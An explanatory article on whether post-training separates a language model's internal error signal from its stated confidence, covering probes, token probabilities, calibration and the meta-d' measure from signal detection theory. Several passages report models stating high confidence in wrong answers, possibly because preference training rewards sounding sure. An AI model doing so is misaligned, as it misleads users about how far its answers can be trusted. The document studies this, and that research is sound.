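# Measuring whether post-training separates a model's internal error signal from its stated confidence

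## The three confidence signals and what tuning could do to them

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict how a text continues. It answers questions by producing such continuations, and some of its answers are wrong. Researchers have three ways to estimate from the model itself how likely an answer is to be right. They can train a small classifier on the activations in its hidden layers, compute a confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer, or ask it to write a number for how sure it is. The three estimates can disagree. Some researchers suspect that post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, widens the disagreement because the written number comes to carry less information about errors while the hidden layers retain it.

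A model can express high confidence in a wrong solution to a mathematics problem while a classifier that reads its activations rates the solution as likely to be wrong. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports this mismatch for 65% of wrong solutions, where written confidence was at least 4 on a five-point scale and the classifier put the chance of error above one half. Wrong solutions had an average written confidence of 4.55 and right ones 4.87, so a reader could hardly tell them apart by written confidence. The study does not show whether tuning caused the mismatch, because it did not compare a model with its own earlier, untuned version.

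### Base models and post-training

A base model is a model trained only to predict text. Developers show it text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. A base model can continue a list of quiz questions and answers, but it has not been separately trained to follow a request such as "state your confidence from 0 to 100".

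Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it usually runs in stages. In supervised instruction tuning, developers collect requests with good responses and train the model to predict the responses. In preference training, which comes next, people or another model compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these choices and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where the reward comes from a correct final answer or a program that passes its tests. A tuned model is one that has gone through any of these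 stages.

The training objective affects a model's confidence. Next-token prediction uses a proper loss, which a model can minimise only by assigning the true probabilities. Supervised tuning keeps this loss but changes the training text. Preference training drops it and rewards responses that raters prefer, whatever probability the model gave them. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares the base model Mistral-7B with a supervised version of it and a version with DPO on top. The DPO version had the worst match between confidence and accuracy. A finding about "tuned models" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which stages of tuning the models went through.

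Tuning also changes a model's usual input format to a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier work had tested tuned models only inside this template, so nobody could tell how much of their miscalibration came from the format.

### How researchers obtain the three signals

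Answer probability comes straight from the model's output. For a written answer of T tokens, the usual measure is the average log-probability,

$$\frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_T}{T},$$

where p_1 is the probability that the model gave to the first token after seeing the question, p_2 is the probability that it gave to the second token after seeing the question and the first token, and so on. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and their geometric mean, which is the exponential of the average log-probability, is about 0.71. Without the averaging, long answers would look doubtful merely for being long.

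Free-text answers have another difficulty. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but the model divides its probability between them, as Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, noted. Multiple-choice questions avoid this. The researcher takes the model's raw scores z for the option letters and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function,

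$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the probability of the chosen letter is the confidence. Kadavath and colleagues also introduced a measure called P(True): the model proposes an answer, a second prompt asks whether that answer is true, and the researcher reads off the probability of "True". The literature has not settled where this belongs. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, count it as an implicit measure, because the model never writes down a level of confidence, whereas *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists it with the ways in which a model can state its confidence.

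Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model writes when asked how confident it is. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) used one prompt that asked only how confident the model was of answering correctly, and another that asked for both the answer and the confidence. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes an experiment with a 0–100 scale in which more than 75% of the responses fell on just three values. When responses cluster like this, which is called saturation if it happens near the top of the scale, stated confidence does little to distinguish one answer from another.

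A probe score takes more work, because the researcher has to build the instrument. Yuan and colleagues had each model solve 100 mathematics problems and labelled every solution right or wrong. They recorded the hidden activations at the last token of each solution, a vector h for each layer, and fitted a logistic regression

$$p(\text{error} \mid h) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b),$$

in which the weights w and the constant b come from the labelled examples and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. They kept the layer that did best in cross-validation, then tested the probe on other problems.

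What a probe measures depends on the labels used to train it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted mistakes in the earlier steps of arithmetic problems and trained probes to detect them. Given a random pair of one corrupted and one clean problem, the probes scored the corrupted one higher more than 98% of the time. But on problems the model otherwise got right, the same scores were near chance (between 47% and 53%) at predicting whether the planted mistake would make the final answer wrong. The probes detected mistakes in the prompt, not whether the model's own answer was wrong.

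Yuan and colleagues tested all three signals on 200 new problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, measuring how often a random wrong solution looks more doubtful than a random right one. The figure was 95% for the probe and about 67% for both average log-probability and stated confidence. Some of the probe's lead must come from its labelled examples, which the other two signals did not use. The ranking of those two varies across the literature. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which stated values separate errors less well than token probabilities do. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* shows that which signal looks better can depend on the method of comparison, even for the same answers.

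### Calibration and type-2 sensitivity

Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. Type-2 sensitivity is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, whatever its average confidence, and a model can have it without being calibrated or be calibrated without having it.

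Two hypothetical models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A gives every answer 70% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the 30 errors. Model B gives 99% confidence to each right answer and 91% to each wrong one. It is badly overconfident, but a user who discards every answer below 95% keeps exactly the 70 right ones.

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin, with larger bins counting for more:

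$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

N is the number of answers, |B_m| is the number in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence within the bin. Model A has an ECE of 0. Model B has an ECE of 0.266 if its two confidence values share a bin and 0.280 if they do not, so ECE depends somewhat on the choice of bins. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add that a model can push its ECE towards zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as model A does. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues more broadly that calibration scores mix up how much a model knows with how well its confidence tracks that knowledge.

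The split also appears in real models. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports results on AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test in African languages and English. On the English questions, stated confidence and answer probability had nearly the same ECE, but stated confidence ranked the answers less well.

Sensitivity matters more than calibration for judging what tuning does, because a rise in ECE after tuning could mean either a loss of information or only a shift in the scale. A table that converts stated confidence to better numbers would fix model B but not model A, whose numbers don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Most measures of sensitivity also change with the model's accuracy on the task, and psychologists devised a measure called meta-d' to correct for this.

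### Where the suspicion came from

The idea that tuning harms a model's confidence goes back to two reports on models now several generations old. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the options had visible letters, but that versions with RLHF looked very badly calibrated. Dividing the raw scores by a single "temperature" of 2.5 before the softmax, which flattens the probabilities, largely fixed the calibration on three different tests. This correction cannot change how questions rank by confidence when there are two options, and it can only partly change the ranking when there are four. Its success therefore suggests that RLHF had mostly made the probabilities too extreme and that much of the information about errors was still there. Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned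 that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature could undo.

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included two calibration plots for a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The base model's answer probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the tuned model's did not. OpenAI concluded that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

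Both reports measured the calibration of answer probabilities, but neither compared stated confidence or probes before and after tuning. They therefore don't establish that tuning separates a model's internal error signal from its stated confidence. Developers have published little on calibration since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

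### Four hypotheses

Tuning may hide a signal that stays intact. Human raters tend to mark down answers that express uncertainty, so preference training could plausibly reward a model for sounding sure whether or not it is right. Steyvers and Peters, in an earlier preprint, raise this as a possible reason why models so seldom express doubt. This explanation is one form of the readout-failure hypothesis, which Miao and Ungar describe as "a failure to read out signals that are already present". If it is correct, a probe should work about as well on the tuned model as on the base model, while stated confidence gets worse at picking out errors. If answer probability still picks out errors as well as it did before tuning, the information reaches the output and is lost only when the model writes its confidence as a number.

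Tuning may instead damage the signal itself, because it changes the weights that produce the activations. Kadavath and colleagues observed that reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards whatever behaviour earns the most reward, and such a model could retain less information about the answers it did not give. If the signal is damaged, the probe should get worse along with the other two signals. Researchers would have to train a new probe on the tuned model to find out, because tuning may only have moved the information to where the old probe cannot detect it.

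The internal error signal may also never have influenced stated confidence, even in the base model. When a person writes "I'm 90% sure", the number reflects what that person knows. A base model that learns to predict such sentences has little reason to connect the number with its own chance of being right. Miao and Ungar found some evidence for this in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. One direction in the activations tracked how often the model got a question right over repeated attempts, with a correlation of 0.80, and the direction that tracked its stated confidence was almost perpendicular to it. If this explanation is right, the tuned model inherits the gap, and stated confidence should be poor both before and after tuning. However, a base model may also write poor numbers because it handles the request badly, and its answers alone would not show which explanation is correct.

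Finally, tuning may improve stated confidence. Instruction tuning teaches a model to respond to requests, including requests for a confidence level. Developers can also train on confidence directly. Steyvers and Peters cite studies in which such fine-tuning improved both calibration and sensitivity, though the gains in sensitivity carried over only partly to other subjects. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (2026), the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after it. That comparison overstates the gain, because the first figure comes from written numbers and the second from a linear probe. It also concerns training with confidence as the target, not the ordinary tuning that makes a chat assistant. If ordinary tuning helps as well, stated confidence should separate errors from correct answers better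 in the tuned model than in the base model.

The table gives what each hypothesis predicts for type-2 sensitivity on the way from base model to tuned model.

| Hypothesis | Probe score | Answer probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning hides an intact signal | Stays high | Holds or falls | Falls |
| Tuning damages the signal | Falls | Falls | Falls, or stays low |
| The signal never reached the report | High in both | No firm prediction | Low in both |
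| Tuning improves the report | Holds or rises | No firm prediction | Rises |

When a probe predicts errors well but the model's stated confidence does not, as in the mathematics example, the result is equally consistent with tuning having hidden the signal and with the signal never having reached the stated confidence. Only a comparison with the base model can distinguish these explanations. The effect may also differ by training stage. Instruction tuning could improve the stated confidence and preference training could then make it worse, so comparing only the base and final models would show just the net effect. Liu and colleagues described the effect of post-training on these abilities in July 2026 as "not yet well-established".

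## How meta-d' measures knowledge of one's own errors

Meta-d', which psychologists use to correct for task accuracy, builds on signal detection theory, a model of how an observer tells two kinds of stimulus apart. The observer is whoever or whatever makes the decision. Researchers usually show people simple images, but the stimuli could also be true and false statements.

### Telling two stimuli apart

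Call the two kinds of stimulus S1 and S2. On each trial the observer meets one of them and has to say which it is. The theory assumes that the stimulus produces a single number inside the observer, the evidence x, which varies randomly from trial to trial. For S1 stimuli the evidence follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a low mean, and for S2 stimuli a normal distribution with a higher mean. The standard version gives both distributions the same standard deviation σ. The distance between the means, in units of σ, is d' ("d prime"):

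$$d' = \frac{\mu_{S2}-\mu_{S1}}{\sigma}.$$

By convention, σ is 1 and zero lies halfway between the means, so the means are −d'/2 and +d'/2. The observer answers "S2" when x is above a criterion c and "S1" otherwise. Because the distributions overlap, some evidence falls on the wrong side of c no matter where the observer sets c.

Researchers cannot see x, but they can count answers. The hit rate (HR) is the share of S2 stimuli that the observer calls "S2", and the false alarm rate (FAR) is the share of S1 stimuli that the observer also calls "S2". The function z, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ, turns these proportions into distances in standard deviations:

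$$d' = z(\text{HR}) - z(\text{FAR}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(\text{HR}) + z(\text{FAR})].$$

An observer with a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16% has z values of 1 and −1, so d' is 2 and c is 0. If the same observer becomes reluctant to answer "S2" and raises the criterion to 1, the hit rate drops to 50% and the false alarm rate to 2.3%. Accuracy falls from 84% to 74% if the two stimuli are equally common. The z values are now 0 and −2, so d' is still 2. Percent correct depends on both the ability to tell the stimuli apart and any preference for one answer, while d' measures only the ability, as long as the model's assumptions hold.

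### Telling one's own right answers from wrong ones

The observer can also rate confidence in each answer. In psychology, naming the stimulus is called the type-1 task, and rating confidence in the answer is called the type-2 task. If confidence is rated only "high" or "low", the type-2 hit rate (HR2) is the share of correct answers rated high, and the type-2 false alarm rate (FAR2) is the share of errors rated high.

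The model needs only a small addition to produce such ratings. The further the evidence lies from the criterion, the more likely the answer is to be right, so the observer can give high confidence whenever x is far enough from c. The psychologists Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, work through an observer with d' = 2 and c = 0 who gives high confidence when x is above 1 or below −1. The two sides mirror each other, so the "S2" answers are enough for the calculation. An S2 stimulus produces evidence above 0, and so a correct answer, with probability 0.841. It produces evidence above 1 with probability 0.500. For an S1 stimulus, where an "S2" answer is an error, the two probabilities are 0.159 and 0.023. Therefore

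$$\text{HR2} = \frac{0.500}{0.841} \approx 0.59, \qquad \text{FAR2} = \frac{0.023}{0.159} \approx 0.14.$$

In 1,000 trials, this observer gives about 841 correct answers and 159 wrong ones. It has high confidence in about 500 of the correct answers and 23 of the wrong ones. Even an ideal observer, whose confidence ratings use all the evidence that went into the answer, is sometimes confidently wrong, because misleading evidence is occasionally strong.

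A scale with more than two levels gives more than one pair of rates. A researcher can split a four-point scale between 1 and 2, between 2 and 3, or between 3 and 4, counting ratings above the split as high confidence. Plotting HR2 against FAR2 for each split gives the type-2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, AUROC2, is 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 when every correct answer gets a higher rating than every error. If straight lines join the points, the area equals the probability that a random correct answer has a higher rating than a random error, with ties counted as half. For a two-level scale, this area is (1 + HR2 − FAR2)/2, or about 0.73 in the example.

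AUROC2 needs no assumption about the shape of any distribution, so researchers can compute it for almost any confidence signal. But it also depends on how well the observer does the type-1 task. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain this with an observer who has no type-1 sensitivity. Half of the observer's answers are right by luck, and nothing in the evidence distinguishes them from the wrong ones, so AUROC2 has to be 0.5 however carefully the observer rates confidence.

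The effect continues above chance. As d' grows, the means move away from the criterion, so most correct answers come from evidence far from it. An error occurs only when the evidence falls on the wrong side of the criterion, and such evidence seldom falls far beyond it, so most errors get low confidence. The table applies the formulas to three ideal observers with no response bias. The high-confidence columns use the cut one unit from the midpoint. AUROC2 assumes a continuous rating scale, so for d' = 2 it is 0.80 rather than the 0.73 of the two-level scale.

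| d' | Accuracy | Correct answers with high confidence | Errors with high confidence | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 45% | 22% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 59% | 14% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 74% | 9% | 0.90 |

All three observers use their evidence perfectly when they rate confidence. If post-training moved a model from the first row to the second, its AUROC2 would rise by 0.14 only because it had become better at the task. A large enough rise in accuracy could also hide a loss of information from the confidence signal.

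People show the same dependence. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on large datasets in which people made two-choice perceptual judgments and rated their confidence. In the three datasets with several difficulty levels, AUROC2 was on average 2.29 standard deviations higher in the easiest condition than in the hardest.

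### From the ratings back to a d'

The d' formula doesn't work on the type-2 rates, as z(HR2) − z(FAR2), because it assumes that the evidence behind correct answers and the evidence behind errors are both normally distributed with equal variance. Galvin, Podd, Drga and Whitmore showed in 2003 that this can't be true if the type-1 distributions are themselves normal with equal variance. The type-1 criterion cuts each of those distributions in two, and the pieces are not normal. For the ideal observer with d' = 2, the formula gives 1.12 when high confidence starts half a unit from the midpoint, 1.30 when it starts at one unit and 1.50 at two, even though the observer is no better at recognising errors.

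Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, kept the type-1 model and used it to infer a d' from the confidence ratings. For an ideal observer, d' and c completely determine the type-2 ROC curves, so a researcher can look for the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed curves. This value, called meta-d', is in the same units as d', which lets researchers compare the two directly.

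The fitting procedure in the 2014 chapter has these steps:

1. Calculate d' and c from the answers alone, ignoring the confidence ratings. Divide c by d' to get the relative criterion c'.
2. Set up an ideal observer whose sensitivity, meta-d', is unknown, and place its type-1 criterion at meta-d' × c'.
3. Give this observer confidence criteria on both sides of the type-1 criterion. A scale with H levels needs H − 1 on each side, so a four-point scale has six confidence criteria and seven unknowns in all.
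4. For trial values of the unknowns, calculate how often the ideal observer would give each rating after each combination of stimulus and answer. For a correct "S2" answer, the chance of a rating of at least h, whose criterion is k_h, is

$$P(\text{conf} \ge h \mid S2, \text{“}S2\text{”}) = \frac{1-\Phi(k_h - \text{meta-}d'/2)}{1-\Phi(\text{meta-}c - \text{meta-}d'/2)}.$$

5. Adjust the unknowns, keeping the criteria in order, until the observed ratings are as probable as possible. In symbols, maximise the sum of n log P, where n is the number of times a rating followed a given stimulus and answer and P is the probability from step 4.
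6. Divide meta-d' by d' to get the M-ratio.

The relative criterion in step 1 keeps the ideal observer's response bias similar to the real observer's. In an example from Maniscalco and Lau, an observer with d' = 3 and c = 1 correctly identifies 69% of S2 stimuli. If d' falls to 1 and c stays at 1, the criterion lies above the S2 mean and the observer identifies only 31%. Holding constant another common measure of bias, the ratio of the two distributions' heights at the criterion, would lower the figure to below 1%. Holding the relative criterion c' at 1/3 gives 57%, the closest of the three to the original.

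Step 4 treats "S1" and "S2" answers separately, which matters when an observer is more readily confident in one answer than in the other. Suppose an observer with d' = 2 and c = 0 gives high confidence to "S1" answers below −1.5 and to "S2" answers above 0.76. Across both answers, 14% of errors get high confidence, as before, but only 54% of correct answers do. A pooled AUROC2 therefore falls, while meta-d' remains 2 because the method counts the unequal cutoffs as bias. Maniscalco and Lau accept that a researcher might instead want to count them as a loss of sensitivity, and offer separate code for that.

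### A worked example

Suppose an observer has a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16%, so that d' is 2 and c is 0. In 1,000 trials, the observer again gives 841 correct answers and makes 159 errors. It gives high confidence to 500 of the correct answers (59.4%), the same number as the ideal observer. But it also gives high confidence to 48 of the errors (30%), while the ideal observer would do so for only 23.

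Since c is 0, the relative criterion is 0 as well. The ratings are symmetrical, so only two unknowns remain, meta-d' (written m below) and the distance k of the confidence cut from the midpoint. They have to satisfy two equations:

$$\frac{1-\Phi(k-m/2)}{\Phi(m/2)} = 0.594, \qquad \frac{1-\Phi(k+m/2)}{1-\Phi(m/2)} = 0.30.$$

The solution is m ≈ 1.24 and k ≈ 0.78. As a check, m/2 is 0.62 and Φ(0.62) is 0.732. The first numerator is 1 − Φ(0.163) = 0.435, and dividing by 0.732 gives 0.594. The second is 1 − Φ(1.403) = 0.080, and dividing by 1 − 0.732 = 0.268 gives 0.30. The M-ratio is 1.24/2, or 0.62.

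In 1,000 trials, 25 extra high-confidence errors lower the M-ratio from 1 to 0.62. On the same two-level ratings, AUROC2 falls from 0.73 to 0.65, but a reader could not interpret that drop without knowing the observer's accuracy.

Maniscalco and Lau also tested the method on a simulated observer with a known defect. It had a d' of 2 and based its confidence ratings on a noisier copy of the evidence, with added noise as large as the original spread. After 10 million simulated trials, the fit gave a meta-d' of 1.07. They point out that different defects could have produced an equally good fit, so meta-d' measures how informative the ratings are without identifying the cause. For example, Fleming and Lau mention that meta-d' also falls when the observer's confidence criteria drift from trial to trial.

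### Reading an M-ratio

An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones as well as an ideal observer's would, given the same d'. A ratio below 1 means that the ratings contain less information than was available, judging by the answers. Fleming and Lau interpret a value of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the evidence is lost between the decision and the confidence rating. Maniscalco and Lau first applied the method in 2012, to people doing a visual task, and found that type-2 sensitivity was close to the ideal but significantly below it.

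Meta-d' and the M-ratio can rank two observers differently. Suppose A and B both have a meta-d' of 1, but A has a d' of 1 and B has a d' of 2. Their ratings are equally good at picking out errors, so someone who wants to discard unreliable answers has no reason to prefer either set. But A has an M-ratio of 1 and B has one of only 0.5, because B had better evidence and used a smaller share of it in the ratings. The M-ratio is more relevant to whether tuning separates a model's stated confidence from its internal error signal.

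The value can exceed 1 because the ideal observer's limit applies only to confidence based on the same evidence as the answer. People sometimes get further information after responding and realise that they made a mistake. A probe can have a similar advantage. It may read activations that the model computed after settling on its answer, as Yuan and colleagues' probe did at the last token of a finished solution. It may also pick up information in the hidden layers that never influenced the answer, and it can learn from its labelled training examples which sorts of question the model tends to get wrong.

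An M-ratio above or below 1 can have several causes. Rahnev advises researchers not to assume automatically that a low ratio reflects lost signal or a high one extra signal. Mixing easy and hard trials in one analysis can inflate the ratio. An observer can predict some errors just by noticing which trials are hard, without insight into any particular answer, while the meta-d' model uses a single d' for the whole set. Random changes in the confidence criteria lower the ratio even though the evidence is intact. A low M-ratio for stated confidence is therefore compatible with the readout-failure hypothesis but cannot establish it.

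### Weaknesses in human research

The M-ratio removes most of the dependence on task performance. In Rahnev's comparison, meta-d' rose by an average of 2.47 standard deviations from the hardest to the easiest condition, while the M-ratio fell by 0.18. Subtracting d' from meta-d' worked less well, as the difference fell by 0.58. *Measuring metacognitive performance* likewise found, in simulations and in human data, that the difference depends heavily on performance and the ratio much less. The ratio seems to overcorrect a little, so a slight fall in M-ratio alongside a rise in accuracy would be weak evidence that confidence had become less informative.

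The M-ratio, which is meta-d' divided by d', is unreliable when d' is small because the division magnifies errors in meta-d'. An error of 0.1 in meta-d' changes the M-ratio by 0.05 when d' is 2, but by 0.5 when d' is 0.2. Rahnev recommends tasks with a d' above 1, or an accuracy above roughly 69%. Fleming and Lau suggest taking the logarithm of the ratio before averaging over observers, which reduces the influence of extreme values but doesn't correct a badly estimated d'.

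Under the model, average confidence should not affect meta-d'. To test this, Rahnev recoded people's ratings so that the same trials had generally lower or generally higher confidence. Higher confidence increased meta-d' by 0.44 standard deviations and the M-ratio by 0.27, which suggests that real ratings don't follow the model exactly. AUROC2 rose by 0.51, even though Fleming and Lau describe it as free of bias. A coarse rating scale can explain some of the change in AUROC2. If the ideal observer with d' = 2 has only two ratings and moves the cutoff for high confidence from one unit to two, AUROC2 drops from 0.73 to 0.59 because most answers are now tied at "low", while meta-d' stays at 2. None of the 17 measures changed significantly with response bias, the preference for one answer over the other, but the only dataset for this test had ten participants.

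Small samples are a more serious problem, because meta-d' depends on how confidence is distributed among the errors, and an accurate observer makes few errors. In 100 trials, the observer in the worked example makes about 16 errors. About five of these should get high confidence, but the number could easily be three or seven by chance. If everything else stays the same, the M-ratio is 0.88 with three high-confidence errors and 0.34 with seven. Some combinations of stimulus, answer and rating may also never occur. Researchers often then add a small constant to every count so that no rate is exactly 0 or 1, but this can bias the estimate too.

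*Measuring metacognitive performance* found the M-ratio quite unreliable at the usual numbers of trials. Rahnev's results were better, probably because that analysis used large datasets and kept difficulty levels apart. The correlation between scores from odd and even trials, averaged over the 17 measures, was 0.42 with 50 trials and 0.86 with 100. Scores from different days agreed much less. Even with 400 trials, the M-ratio's reliability across days was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. Low agreement of this kind mainly hurts studies that rank people against one another. Comparing the same observer under two conditions is closer to comparing one model before and after tuning, and it can still succeed if each estimate is precise. *HMeta-d* partly remedies the problem of small samples by fitting a group of observers together in a Bayesian model, so that each person's estimate draws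 on the others' data.

Changing a small share of confidence ratings can have a large effect on meta-d', even when there are plenty of trials. To check whether the measures respond to real losses of information, Rahnev lowered confidence by one point on some correct answers and raised it by one point on some errors. In a dataset with 3,000 trials per person, changing 2% of the trials reduced the average meta-d' from 1.14 to 0.98, and changing 6% reduced it to 0.72. All 17 measures fell, as they should. Rahnev had already excluded participants with an accuracy below 60% or above 95%, because their scores can be unstable. For the same reason, the analysis left out anyone who gave the same confidence rating on more than 85% of trials, which language models often do.

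The remaining weakness is the assumption that the evidence for S1 and S2 varies equally. Maniscalco and Lau simulated an observer whose evidence varied less for S1 than for S2, with a standard deviation 0.7 times as large. The observer based its confidence on the full evidence, with no added noise, but the standard analysis returned a d' of 1.7 and a meta-d' of 1.47, an M-ratio of 0.86. When they fitted the two answers separately, meta-d' was 1.05 for "S1" answers and 2.40 for "S2" answers. A researcher who saw only these numbers might conclude that the observer had poor insight into one kind of answer and better than ideal insight into the other.

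Allowing unequal variances in the fit does not solve this, because researchers usually estimate the variances from the same confidence ratings. In a second simulation, an observer with equal variances but noisy confidence for "S1" answers only produced ratings much like those of an observer with unequal variances. Maniscalco therefore recommends assuming equal variances unless the researcher can measure them without using confidence (*Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, the web page that distributes the fitting code). Measuring them this way takes another experiment, in which the researcher changes how often each stimulus appears, or what each kind of answer earns, and records how the hit and false alarm rates change. Rahnev computed all the ratio and difference scores under the equal-variance assumption too, and still found no measure that clearly outperformed the M-ratio.

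## When meta-d' is valid for a language model, and what a full test requires

Meta-d' applies to tasks in which an observer chooses between two answers. Researchers often give language models open-ended questions, such as "Which river flows through Baghdad?" A wrong answer could name any other river, so the model is not distinguishing between two kinds of stimulus. Cacioli computed meta-d' for questions like these in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* and withdrew the results later in 2026.

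### The M-ratios that Cacioli withdrew

The study covered three tuned models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct) and one base model, Llama-3-8B. Each model answered 5,000 questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a set of queries people typed into a search engine. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and Cacioli ran every question at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 answers. The confidence signal was answer probability, measured as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The table gives the first version's main results, for TriviaQA at a temperature of 1.

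| Model | Accuracy | d' | meta-d' | M-ratio (95% interval) | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 43% | 1.60 | 1.36 | 0.85 (0.77–0.94) | 0.86 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 43% | 1.41 | 1.47 | 1.05 (0.95–1.15) | 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54% | 1.39 | 1.36 | 0.98 (0.89–1.08) | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.05 (0.91–1.19) | 0.75 |

Mistral seemed to have the best evidence about its errors but to use it least efficiently. AUROC2 and M-ratio ranked the models in opposite orders. M-ratios also differed between subjects. Gemma's ranged from 0.81 for science to 1.51 for geography, but the planned test found a significant difference between subjects only in Mistral. In two models, raising the temperature changed d' but had little effect on meta-d'. Cacioli took this to mean that temperature affects how readily a model shows high confidence, not how informative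 the confidence is.

Cacioli advised developers to choose by M-ratio if they plan to discard low-confidence answers, because Gemma was right on 77.4% of the more confident half of its answers and Mistral on 70.7%. But Gemma was already 17 points ahead with no answers discarded. Dropping the less confident half raised Mistral's accuracy by 28 points and Gemma's by 17, so Mistral's confidence was better at identifying errors, as its higher AUROC2 suggests.

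In the revised version of July 2026, Cacioli withdrew the M-ratios because open-ended answering contains no two-way decision, and the arithmetic supports withdrawing them. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) accept that a researcher can relabel open-ended answers as "correct" and "incorrect" and then run the usual analysis, but warn that some of its assumptions may no longer hold.

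### One table of counts for both measures

An open-ended question has no S1 and S2, so Cacioli's first version treated wrong answers as S1 and right answers as S2. Cacioli sorted each model's answers into eight bins by log-probability and counted the right and wrong answers in each bin. The fitting software then treated the lower four bins as "S1" responses and the upper four as "S2" responses, although no model ever gave such a response. The software therefore took both the decision and the confidence in it from the same log-probability.

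Mistral's published figures show what the resulting d' measures. Its accuracy was 9.8% in the quarter of answers with the lowest log-probability, then 19.8%, 53.3% and 88.2% in the next three quarters. The upper half therefore contains 82.7% of its right answers and 25.6% of its wrong ones, and

$$d' = z(0.827) - z(0.256) \approx 0.94 + 0.66 = 1.60,$$

which is the value in the table. This is not a measure of how well Mistral answers quiz questions. It measures how well log-probability separates Mistral's right answers from its wrong ones, which is type-2 sensitivity. That is why Gemma could have the highest accuracy and the lowest d'. For two normal distributions with equal spread, the area under the ROC curve is Φ(d'/√2). The four d' values give areas of 0.87, 0.84, 0.84 and 0.75, all within 0.01 of the AUROC2 values that Cacioli computed directly. In this setup, d' is little more than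 AUROC2 in different units.

Meta-d' is calculated from the same sixteen counts, but it depends on where right and wrong answers lie within each half, while d' depends on how many lie above the midpoint. If the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, both calculations give the same distance, so the M-ratio is 1 for every model.

Suppose the two means are 1.4 standard deviations apart, and a fault then adds random noise as large as the original spread to the log-probabilities. The signal loses much of its information, and meta-d' falls to 1.4/√2, or 0.99. But d' also falls to 0.99, so the M-ratio is still 1. In a real two-choice task, noise in the confidence ratings would lower meta-d' but would not change the answers, so d' would stay the same.

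An M-ratio computed from correctness can still differ from 1, either by chance or because the distributions don't have the assumed shape. The shape of the distributions may explain Mistral's value of 0.85. Cacioli noted that Mistral had the most unequal spread, with one standard deviation only 0.57 times the other. Maniscalco and Lau simulated a milder difference in spread, with no loss of information, and got an M-ratio about as low.

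### Normalised information

Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure that needs no two-way decision, the mutual information between confidence and correctness divided by the entropy of correctness. Entropy expresses uncertainty in bits. For someone who knows only that a model gets a share a of its answers right, the uncertainty about any one answer is

$$H(A) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a).$$

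Learning the model's confidence C in that answer lowers the uncertainty to H(A|C) on average. The drop is the mutual information, I(C;A), and the measure is the drop as a share of the starting uncertainty:

$$\frac{I(C;A)}{H(A)} = 1 - \frac{H(A\mid C)}{H(A)}.$$

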